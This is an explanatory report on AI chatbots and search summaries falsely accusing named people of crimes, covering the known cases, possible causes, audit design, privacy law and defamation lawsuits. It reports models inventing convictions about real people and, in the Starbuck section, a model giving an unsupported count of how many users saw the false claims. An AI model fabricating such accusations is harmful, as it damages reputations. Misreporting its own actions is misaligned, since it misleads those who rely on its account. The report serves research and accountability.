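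Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, near Melbourne, in November 2022. Members of the public then told him that ChatGPT named him as a guilty party in the scandal, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (Wang, Cooper and Eby, 2024) reports that the question asked what role Hood had in "the Securency bribery saga". ChatGPT answered, falsely on every point, that he had faced three counts of conspiring to bribe officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and one of false accounting, had pleaded guilty in 2012, and had been sentenced to two years and three months in prison.

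Hood's lawyers sent OpenAI a formal notice in March 2023. The company rejected the claim, but ChatGPT later returned an error message when users asked about him. When they asked about the scandal itself, it could still make false statements about his part in it. Hood dropped the case in early 2024 and told The Courier that cost was a huge factor (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). Wilding adds that Hood would have struggled to prove that anyone besides the first user had read what ChatGPT said about him.

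The questions in these cases were very different. Bernklau entered only a name and a town, so the crimes had to come from the model or its search results. The question about Hood already mentioned bribery, so ChatGPT could falsely accuse him just by getting his role wrong.

### How a name could pick up someone else's crimes

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, offers an explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). A model learns which words tend to appear together. Bernklau's name appeared above many reports of abuse, violence and fraud, so those words became the most probable in an answer about him. German newspapers often withhold a defendant's full name, which may leave the reporter's as the only full name in the article. A model that has learned the association but not the reporter's role could then name the reporter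 as the culprit.

Thorne inferred this from Copilot's answers. He had not seen the training text and wrote that Bernklau's articles "must presumably" be in it. He similarly explains the false claim that the radio host Mark Walters defrauded a foundation by pointing out that both promote gun rights, so their names probably occur in similar texts. An explanation this flexible can fit almost any accusation after the fact, so a proper test needs predictions written down beforehand.

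### Experiments on words that occur together

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models link a name to a detail more easily when the two often appear close together. They used open models whose training text included emails from the energy company Enron, and asked for the email addresses that belonged to 3,294 names. The largest model got 3.3 percent right with the most effective prompt. Accuracy rose when name and address had appeared together more often and fewer characters apart. To combine both factors, they used a score:

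association score = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the number of times the two items appear within a given range of distances, and wᵢ is the weight for that range. The weight is 1 for distances of up to 10 characters and falls to 0.05 for distances of 100 to 200. Suppose a defendant's name appears within 10 characters of the word "fraud" five times, and a reporter's byline appears about 150 characters from it in 200 articles. The defendant scores 5 and the reporter 10, so a reporter who has written many articles about fraud could outscore a defendant whose name appears closer to the word. But the researchers chose these weights themselves and tested true pairs rather than false charges.

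The relative frequency of competing facts may matter too. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) reports that errors increase in proportion to the logarithm of how much more common the dominant fact is. If the same rule held for Hood, the risk would rise by the same amount each time text about the scandal's offenders grew tenfold relative to text about its whistleblower.

A model can also learn that two things belong together without learning how. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, trained models on invented facts, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each in ten wordings. They then compared two probabilities:

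negation ratio = P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is") / P("Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is not")

A model that had learned the fact would give a ratio well above 1. The trained models gave ratios close to 1, although they strongly favored Copperton over other cities. Llama 3 8B correctly answered every simple question about the facts but only 38.8 percent of the questions that required combining two facts. After training on text that conveyed the same facts indirectly, it answered 92.5 percent of the two-fact questions correctly.

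Errors that come from real associations may also be harder to prevent. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* gives the example of a model placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago, a city often mentioned with him. Inside the model, such errors look much like correct recall. Training a model to decline to answer worked for 82 percent of errors that had no basis in what it had learned about the subject, but for only 33 percent of errors that had such a basis. If false accusations against court reporters come from real associations, this training may protect reporters less than it protects unknown people.

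### Experiments on who did what

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, examined how four models represent sentences internally. They compared 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a version that kept the meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and one that reversed the roles ("The author saved the lawyer"). In all four models, the original's representation was closer to that of the reversed sentence than to that of the sentence with the same meaning. People who rated the same pairs judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar.

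Some of BERT's attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, still tracked roles reliably. BERT was the only model on which the researchers could run this test. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) reports a similar weakness. Swapping two people's roles in a sentence raised models' surprisal, a measure of how unlikely they rate the text, less than replacing a noun did.

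These were small or old models without chat training, and current chatbots can usually tell who saved whom in a short sentence. But newer models still have trouble with negation, which matters for people who were acquitted or never charged. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases when a question was negated, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on documents that label a claim as false can make them treat it as true. A model trained on an article that clears someone could therefore treat the accusation as true.

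None of these experiments tested bylines or criminal accusations, and none compared occupations. The election audits covered only candidates, and Staufer and Morehouse did not compare their volunteers by job. The case that occupation changes the risk therefore rests on a few incidents and a plausible mechanism, which are not enough to show whether a court reporter faces a higher risk than a sports reporter, or how much higher.

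### What the mechanism predicts

If the explanation is right, the risk should depend on a person's role in reports of crime, and the false charge should resemble the cases they dealt with. heise suggests that lawyers and judges could also be affected but does not test this. The table extends the prediction and gives each group a comparison.

| Person | Connection to the crime | Predicted false charge | Comparison group |
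|---|---|---|---|
| Court reporter | Wrote about the trial | An offence from a trial they covered | Sports reporters at the same outlet |
| Defence lawyer | Represented the accused | A client's offence | Lawyers who handle property sales |
| Judge | Sentenced the offender | An offence from their court | Judges in commercial courts |
| Police officer | Investigated the case | An offence they investigated | Fire officers who speak to the press |
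| Whistleblower | Reported the wrongdoing | The wrongdoing they reported | Managers at similar companies |
| Victim | Suffered the offence | The offence against them | Survivors of accidents |

The risk should also rise with exposure, so a reporter with 500 trial reports should face more accusations than one with 50.

Some known incidents involve people outside these groups. Search Engine Land's *Doctor* reports that Ed Hope, a British doctor and YouTuber, said Google's AI had falsely accused him of selling sick notes. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI Overview that allegedly called him a convicted sex offender. He learned of it when a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. No court has tested his claims. These cases show that other people are at risk too, but they don't refute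 the prediction, which concerns rates.

Hope's case also shows why a charge that fits someone's job is weak evidence. Only doctors are likely to be accused of selling sick notes, including doctors who have never been involved in such a case. The test should look for details of particular cases.

### Comparing crime reporters with sports reporters

Crime and sports reporters at the same newspaper make a good first comparison because they write for the same readers, and their articles probably enter training text by the same route. Journalists in many countries have no professional register like the ones for lawyers, so the auditor can build a list from newspaper archives. The list might include everyone with at least 100 signed articles in five years. The auditor could count someone as a crime reporter if at least half of those articles are about criminal cases, and as a sports reporter if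 almost none are.

The auditor then pairs each crime reporter with a sports reporter of the same gender, country and prominence. Measuring prominence takes two counts, one of articles by the person and one of articles about them. A reporter can have thousands of bylines while hardly anyone has written about their life, and with a single count the auditor couldn't distinguish that reporter from a celebrity columnist.

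Large samples may be hard to find. Detecting even a fivefold rise, from 0.6 to 3 percent, requires about 480 people per group, calculated by the method used for demographic groups. An audit of a few hundred pairs could therefore detect only a very large effect.

Each pair gets the same questions in three versions. For an invented reporter called Ruth Poe, they would be:

- "Who is Ruth Poe from Leeds?"
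- "Who is Ruth Poe, the journalist from Leeds?"
- "Who is Ruth Poe, the court reporter from Leeds?" (or "the sports reporter", for the other group)

Naming a reporter's job in the question could help, because it explains why her name appears beside crimes. Wang and Song's models did not confuse ordinary people with celebrities when the text contradicted facts about the celebrity's life. But "court reporter" also introduces the subject of trials, which could make an accusation more likely. "Journalist" avoids that problem because the same word is used for both groups. The main comparison should use one wording, chosen in advance.

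### Checking whether the charge matches the caseload

Before asking any questions, the auditor lists the cases each reporter covered, with the offence, place, year and defendant's age. Labellers then decide whether each false accusation matches a particular case, only a kind of offence, or nothing on the list. The sports reporters need lists too, since they may have covered doping or match-fixing.

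Some matches will occur by chance because many court reporters cover similar crimes. To estimate how many, the auditor can shuffle the lists of cases among the accused crime reporters and have labellers judge the matches again, without knowing which list belongs to whom. Suppose the chatbot falsely accuses 30 crime reporters, and 12 of the accusations match a case on the reporter's own list. If an average of two match after shuffling, the accusations probably come from the reporters' own work. If 11 still match, the chatbot may be inventing common crimes.

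A match to a real case also makes the model's claim easier to check. If the labeller finds the actual defendant, the record shows both that the crime happened and that someone else committed it.

### How web search could help or hurt

A search may find a staff page that describes the person as a reporter, which would correct a false association from training. It may also return the person's trial reports, with their name directly above a headline about an abuser. Short extracts make it easier to confuse the two if they keep the byline and headline but drop the sentence that identifies the defendant. Copilot used web search, so its accusations against Bernklau may have come from misread search results instead of training.

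The answers changed after news outlets covered the error. When a journalist at The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau, it said that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Perplexity gave a similar answer. But Copilot's links included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem. Nieman Lab says Microsoft had prepared Copilot's corrected answer, while The Decoder attributes it to a broadcaster's report. An outside auditor could not tell from the answer alone which explanation was right.

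An experiment with prepared pages can separate these causes. The auditor writes a trial report and randomly assigns an invented name to the role of reporter, judge, lawyer, witness, victim or defendant. The model reads the page and answers a question about that person. Everything else stays the same, so a difference in false accusations between reporters and witnesses must come from the role. Adding a staff biography to half the pages would show how much it helps.

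The same random assignment can test the effect of training. An auditor could train an open model on a small archive of invented news, varying each person's role and number of articles, and then ask the model about each person without showing it any article. For real reporters, the auditor could choose an open model with public training text and count how often each name appears near words for crimes. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) similarly counted names in Dolma, the published training text of the OLMo models.

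### Other explanations for a difference

Crime reporters might get more accusations just because models answer more questions about them, even if the answers are equally accurate for both groups. Matching on the amount of text reduces this problem, and publishing abstentions lets readers check whether any of it remains.

Journalists are also more likely to discover false claims and publicise them. This can explain why they appear in collected incidents, but it can't explain a gap between occupations in an audit with the same number of questions about each person.

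True disciplinary records complicate the audit more for lawyers and police officers, and labellers need to find them before counting accusations. The auditor can also repeat the comparison without the people who have these records, in case a real reprimand leads the model to invent a worse one. False claims about lawyers are easier to contradict than false claims about journalists because lawyers are listed in registers, so a comparison between the two professions needs both the lower and upper bounds.

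The labelling can itself create a difference between occupations. A correct biography of a crime reporter mentions murder and fraud, so a judge model may wrongly flag more harmless answers about crime reporters than about sports reporters. Human reviewers should therefore read every flagged answer in both groups.

### Stereotypes about jobs are a separate question

In this test, the auditor already knows the person's job and measures false accusations. Research on occupational bias, such as the 2015 study of image results, often measures which jobs a system associates with a gender or a name. A model that wrongly assumes a woman is a nurse has made a mistake about her occupation but hasn't accused her of anything.

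Stereotypes could still affect the result if a model associates a whole profession with an offence, such as accountants with fraud. It might then accuse an accountant who has no connection to any fraud case. A baseline of invented people with the same jobs can help distinguish stereotyping from role confusion, which should mainly affect real reporters and involve crimes they covered.

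## Conducting, publishing and using an audit

An audit of false accusations can harm the people named in its prompts. The auditor asks chatbots to write about people who never agreed to take part, and some of the resulting accusations would not otherwise exist. The prompts also send those people's names to AI companies, and publishing an example can spread a false story further.

### Protecting the people tested

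University researchers usually need approval from an ethics committee. But US federal rules define research on human subjects as work that involves contact with living people or uses identifiable private information about them, and a committee could decide that names from a public register fall outside this definition. An auditor can ask for a full review anyway, and describe both the source of the names and the accusations the chatbots are likely to produce. An organisation without a committee can recruit a small panel that includes a lawyer and a member of the profession being tested.

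| Risk | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The audit produces accusations about people who did not consent | Ethics review, and no more questions per person than the design needs |
| Companies receive the names and may train on the conversations | Only a name and one identifying detail in each prompt, with training on conversations switched off |
| Someone leaks the stored answers | Codes instead of names in working files, with the key encrypted and stored separately |
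| A published example spreads the accusation | No names, and altered or omitted details |
| A subject never learns of a serious, recurring accusation | A rule, fixed in advance, for telling people |

Leading questions need the most care because the prompt contains the accusation. If a company trains a model on conversations that ask why a patient sued Jane Roe, the invented dentist, the model could learn to associate her name with lawsuits. Search engines could also start suggesting the same phrases. Binns and Edwards describe the case of Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, who sued Google because its autocomplete feature added words like "escort" to her name. Google replied that the suggestions reflected what many people had searched for. An auditor who sends thousands of searches about a person and lawsuits could in principle create a similar suggestion, so it is safer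 to ask most leading questions about invented people.

Using a judge model may disclose the names to a second company. The auditor can avoid this by running an open model on a local computer, or by replacing names with placeholders before sending the answers. The archive that lets others check the audit also preserves every false accusation the models made, so outside researchers should have to sign an agreement before they see it.

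Removing the name from a published example is often not enough to hide the person's identity, because colleagues might recognise "a Leeds dentist whom the regulator suspended in 2021". The auditor can change the town, year and offence and tell readers so, or describe only the type of accusation. When AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics listed the prompts they had shared with Microsoft, they wrote "[running politician]" in place of the candidate's name.

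### Whether to tell people about accusations

The main argument for telling people is that they can't otherwise protect themselves. Jonathan Turley learned of the accusation against him only because Eugene Volokh emailed him. Someone who knows can warn an employer, complain to the company or see a lawyer before the deadline to sue passes. They may also have evidence nobody else could find.

There are also good reasons not to tell everyone. An accusation that appeared once in ten answers may never reach another reader, while the message about it could cause months of worry. The message could go to a namesake, or be read by a relative or colleague who shares the inbox. The auditor usually can't offer a remedy. If the labellers missed a real conviction, the message would remind someone of a past they may have worked hard to leave behind.

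A reasonable compromise is to contact someone when all of these conditions hold:

1. Two reviewers agree that the claim is about this person, and their search either contradicted it or found no evidence for it.
2. It alleges a serious crime or professional misconduct.
3. It appears again when the auditor repeats the question 50 times.
4. The auditor has a private address that clearly belongs to the person.

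The first message can tell the person that a chatbot made a serious and apparently false statement about them, and offer to send the text, so that they can choose not to read it. The third condition should not apply if the answer also gives a home address, as Copilot did with Martin Bernklau, because a single reader could then endanger the person. For everyone else, a public web page can describe the study, name the register it used and explain how to ask whether they were included.

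### The auditor's legal position in the United States

AI companies' terms of service often restrict automated use of their consumer products. OpenAI's terms, for example, have barred users from extracting output with a program. An auditor who does so may breach the contract, and the company can close the account and end the audit.

Breaking terms of service is less likely to be a crime than it seemed in 2014, when Christian Sandvig and his co-authors warned that some audits might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sandvig and other researchers later challenged the Act, and in 2020 a federal court in Washington concluded that merely violating a website's terms does not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly, holding that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them,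 but not when they misuse information they are allowed to obtain. Typing questions into a public chatbot therefore looks fairly safe. Defeating a CAPTCHA or opening new accounts after a ban is harder to assess.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for independent testing of AI. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing done in good faith and in line with disclosure rules. Each company decides whether to make this promise, so an auditor has to check for it in the terms of the product under test. A promise that covers only security research may not protect someone who is counting false biographies.

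An auditor can also be sued for defamation for repeating what a chatbot wrote. Binns and Edwards explain that in English law, anyone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author, and US law has a similar rule. A report that quotes an accusation and plainly states that it is false carries much less risk than one that leaves the question open. The auditor should therefore never publish an example that identifies someone when the labellers found no evidence either way. The company could also sue if the audit wrongly reports that its product made up a conviction that was in fact real.

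### The auditor's legal position in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, which in an audit includes the auditor as well as the AI company. The auditor needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the subjects' interests, and has to label each stored accusation clearly as a chatbot's output.

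Three other parts of the GDPR matter particularly here:

- Article 10 restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions. It covers the real records that labellers collect, and arguably invented convictions too.
- Article 9 restricts data about ethnicity, health and sex life, which an audit may need for comparing groups or may find in the answers.
- Article 14 requires organisations to inform people whose data came from another source. Researchers can be exempt if this would take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, but they then have to protect people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice.

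National exceptions for research and journalism differ, so an audit in several countries needs advice on each.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers some rights of access to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Google Search and Bing are on the list. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through a national regulator for internal data from these services. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure, and are studying a systemic risk in the EU. An auditor could ask how often users search for named people and how often a filter blocks the answer, then use those figures to weight the audit's rates by real use.

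The right covers AI Overviews, which are part of Google Search, but it covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission has designated it, so the auditor needs to check the current list. The DSA also gives qualifying researchers access to data publicly accessible on a designated service. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. This right may not protect a script that questions a chatbot, because the answers do not exist until someone asks for them.

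### Telling the company and testing again

Giving the company notice lets it correct errors, and a second test shows whether it has. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics did both in their 2023 audit of Bing Chat. Shortly before the elections in early October, they sent Microsoft six German prompts that had produced questionable answers. Microsoft replied that it had corrected some of the answers. About a month later, the researchers ran each of the six prompts at least twice more, along with 14 prompts that Microsoft had not seen.

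| Subject of the prompt | Before notice | After notice |
|---|---|---|
| Polls in Bavaria | Often misreported | Correct in two answers |
| The scandal over Hubert Aiwanger's antisemitic leaflet | False accounts | Short, correct answers; a refusal when the researchers used an unseen prompt |
| Telegram channels about the Swiss elections | Recommended extremist channels | The same refusal three times, in English |
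| Corruption allegations against a candidate | Invented a scandal more often than not | Invented a scandal in two of three answers |

Bing also continued to mix up Swiss candidates, their parties and their cantons. One of the new scandals was about a politician's alleged conflict of interest over a carbon tax for airlines. Bing falsely claimed that he sat on the board of a Swiss airline.

The researchers concluded that little had changed, but their sample was small. Two of the three answers invented a scandal, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9 to 99 percent, so the frequency could have fallen or risen considerably. The result does show that the problem persisted. The researchers also did not give separate totals for the shared and unseen prompts, which would have been the most useful comparison.

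Unseen prompts matter because several kinds of fix look the same when the auditor repeats only the reported question.

| What the auditor tests again | General repair | Block on the person's name | Fix for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported question | No accusation | No answer | No accusation |
| A new question about the same person | Fewer accusations | No answer | Little change |
| New people from the same list | Fewer accusations | Little change | Little change |
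| A namesake of the reported person | Fewer accusations | No answer | Little change |

Testing new people is the best way to check whether a repair is general, but it requires a large sample. Detecting a drop in the per-person rate from 0.6 to 0.3 percent takes about 7,800 people in each round. An auditor with a smaller budget can still use new questions and namesakes to detect blocks and single-prompt fixes.

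Accusations can also seem to disappear when the company has done nothing. If an accusation appears in 5 percent of answers about someone, there is a 60 percent chance that none of ten new answers will contain it. To allow for this, the auditor can split the accused people into two halves at random, then report one half to the company immediately and the other after the second test. If accusations fall by the same amount in both halves, reporting the names didn't cause the fall. The delay leaves the second group exposed for longer, so it should be short, and the auditor should report the most serious cases immediately.

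### Why blocking a name is a poor repair

A filter that blocks a name affects everyone who has it. If a company blocks "Jane Roe" to protect the dentist, its chatbot also stops answering questions about a novelist and a local councillor with the same name. Someone who uses the chatbot to summarise job applications may get an error for any applicant called Jane Roe. A block can also fail to protect the person it is meant for, because users may misspell the name, ask about "the dentist on Park Street", or ask about an event instead of a person, as in Brian Hood's case.

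Companies use filters because the alternatives are difficult, and Binns and Edwards describe several. Retraining a model without certain data is expensive. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the influence of particular documents more cheaply, but they make the model worse at other tasks. Binns and Edwards expect a significant loss of performance if hundreds of thousands of people ask a company to remove their data. For comparison, Google received about three million requests to remove search results in the first five years of the EU's "right to be forgotten". Other methods edit a single fact inside a model, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

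Editing and unlearning make the most sense for something the model learned. If the model makes up a different version of an accusation each time, there may be no stored fact to edit or remove. Training the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks information could help more people, and an audit of new names could measure the effect.

### Complaints under the GDPR

Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, has filed two complaints against OpenAI under this principle. The first, in 2024, concerned a wrong date of birth. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, only block certain prompts.

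The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* reports that the question was simply "who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder a third. The story was false but included real details, such as the city where he was born, according to Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results*. noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March 2025, arguing that such output breaches the accuracy principle. It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. GDPR fines can reach 4 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

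The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority by June 2025. The case was still pending 20 months after filing, according to noyb's case page. ChatGPT has stopped repeating the story, and noyb attributes this to ChatGPT's use of web search. The model may therefore still be able to produce the story without search, and an auditor could check by asking again with search turned off.

The real details in the answer also matter legally. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that language models do not store personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and abstract numbers. Binns and Edwards disagree, because a computer also stores an ordinary document as numbers, and a model uses the surrounding text to tell one person called Müller from another. But they accept that a false sentence about "Mia Müller" may not be personal data if nothing connects it to a particular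 Mia Müller. An auditor can help settle whether there is such a connection by recording which details identify the subject.

An audit could also show a regulator that an error is part of a pattern. If a chatbot falsely accuses 0.6 percent of registered doctors, correcting what it says about one of them does little for the others. A regulator could compare that rate with the rates of similar products, though the rate doesn't determine which steps are reasonable.

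On 28 May 2026, the Munich regional court issued a preliminary injunction prohibiting Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The overview appeared when users followed Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" to the companies' names (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). Google had left the claims uncorrected after the publishers sent a formal letter (ASIS International, 2026). The court treated the overviews as Google's own responsibility, unlike a list of links. The case concerned companies rather than people.

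### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He asked for $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. On 24 July 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. The facts in Judge Adams's opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) come from Starbuck's complaint. They have not been proved, but a judge has to accept them as true when deciding whether to dismiss a case.

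Starbuck says he first complained in December 2023, when Google's chatbot Bard linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had been unable to help and had submitted her resignation the day before. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit covers 22 outputs from 14 August to 17 October of that year. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of violating a restraining order, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them are true.

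According to the court's opinion, Starbuck is suing Google over the 2025 outputs and uses the earlier ones as evidence that Google knew of the problem. Google, however, told the public that the case mostly concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) also describes the claims as being about Bard.

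Google made three main arguments:

- **Nobody else read the outputs.** Starbuck alleges that his children and colleagues received them, and that two people asked him about accusations they had seen. He also says Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call the AI unreliable and then rely on its number. Judge Meghan Adams found the number at least possible, which was enough at this stage.
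- **Google did not act with actual malice.** Both sides accept, for now, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove knowing or reckless falsehood by the people responsible at Google. Adams considered it possible that his letters reached those people and that they did nothing.
- **He suffered no damage that the law recognises.** Adams accepted his account of emotional distress as sufficient for now.

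In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is conceivable, even if it is unlikely. Adams also did not decide whether an AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed for this motion that it can. The ruling shows that such a case can go on to the exchange of evidence, but gives little indication of who will win. An auditor also shouldn't take a chatbot's count of its own users as evidence, since models can misreport even whether they searched the web.

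### Keene v. Google

James Keene, an author, pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs in 1997. He later helped the FBI gather evidence against a suspected serial killer in exchange for a pardon, and his conviction was expunged. He alleges that in May and June 2025, AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one case for murdering three women. Some of these overviews answered a search for "Jimmy Keene net worth". They cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claims.

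On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let the case proceed over three of the four overviews, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). The fourth said that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking". Under the definition used for an audit, a labeller would probably not count this statement as fabricated, because it has a basis in his guilty plea.

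Google had argued in a January brief, summarised in *Google* (Mealey's, 2026), that its disclaimers stop ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. Keene's lawyer said that test searches showed no disclaimer, so Durkin left the question for later. He rejected the argument that a link to a correct source cures a false summary, because many users have no reason to open the link. He also distinguished the case from the one Mark Walters lost against OpenAI. The journalist in that case had chosen to use a chatbot, had seen it invent things before, and had received several warnings, whereas someone who types a name into Google is looking for facts.

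Keene says he complained to Google three times in 2025 and received apologies. According to Bot Mutiny, a small website that covers AI, he filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026 with newer examples. It alleges that AI Overviews repeated the life sentence in June 2026 and called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin" that September. Google had not yet responded when the site reported the allegations.

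Both cases give auditors a reason to save a full screenshot, because the text alone does not show whether there was a disclaimer, how prominent it was or which links appeared beside the answer.

### What a measured rate can prove

An audit can help with some parts of a defamation case, but a rate for a whole profession says little about one plaintiff.

| Question in court | What an audit could contribute | What would still be missing |
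|---|---|---|
| Did the product make this statement? | Stored answers, if the plaintiff was in the sample | Evidence about other dates, versions and prompts |
| Did anyone else read it? | An estimate of how often it appears | The company's records, or a witness |
| Did the company know? | A dated notice that identified the claim | Proof that the responsible people read it |
| Was the company careless? | Rates for rival products under the same conditions | Evidence of what the company could reasonably have done |
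| Was the plaintiff harmed? | Very little | Lost work, distress or damage to reputation |

Knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes in general may not be enough to establish fault. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent things, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known this particular answer would probably be false. A published error rate of 0.3 percent would have a similar weakness. The evidence of knowledge is stronger if someone tells the company by letter about a specific false accusation and the chatbot repeats it a month later. For private people in the United States, who usually need to prove only negligence, the rate could matter more. If a rival product makes a tenth as many false accusations without declining more questions, a court might ask the company to explain the difference.

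The answers an auditor receives are also weak evidence that the accusation deceived anyone, because an auditor expects errors, as the journalist in the Walters case did. To estimate how many other people saw the accusation, the plaintiff needs the company's records. Suppose 2 percent of answers about a dentist contain the accusation, and the records show that users asked about her 50 times. The chance that at least one of them saw it is 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), rising to above 99.9 percent with 500 questions. This assumes that the users asked similar questions and that the answers were independent.

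A low rate of false accusations is not a legal defence. If a chatbot falsely accuses one doctor in 10,000, it may be safer than its rivals, but that doctor can still have a valid claim.

### A reporting checklist

A published audit should give readers the following information, with counts as well as percentages.

| Part of the audit | What to report |
|---|---|
| Definition | The exact test for a fabricated harmful claim, the severity levels, and the treatment of hedges and retractions |
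| People | The list, how the auditor drew names from it, the exclusions, and the numbers by prominence and shared name |
| Questions | Every wording in every language, with separate results for leading questions |
| Product | Name, version, dates, settings, web search, memory, location, and whether the auditor used the website or the API |
| Answers | The number planned, collected and lost, with abstentions and error messages counted separately |
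| Labelling | The sources searched, agreement between labellers, and the error rates of any judge model |
| Rates | Per-answer and per-person rates, the number of repetitions, lower and upper bounds, and margins of error that allow for clustering |
| Concentration | How many people had no accusing answers, one, two and so on |
| Comparisons | Which ones the auditor chose in advance, how the auditor assigned people to groups, and the results with and without adjustment |
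| Ethics | Who reviewed the study, how the auditor protected names, and how many people the auditor told |
| Notice | What the auditor sent to each company and when, the reply, and the results for reported and unseen prompts |
| Interests | Who paid for the audit, and any links to the companies or to people suing them |
| Access | What is public, what is restricted, and how another researcher can apply to see it |
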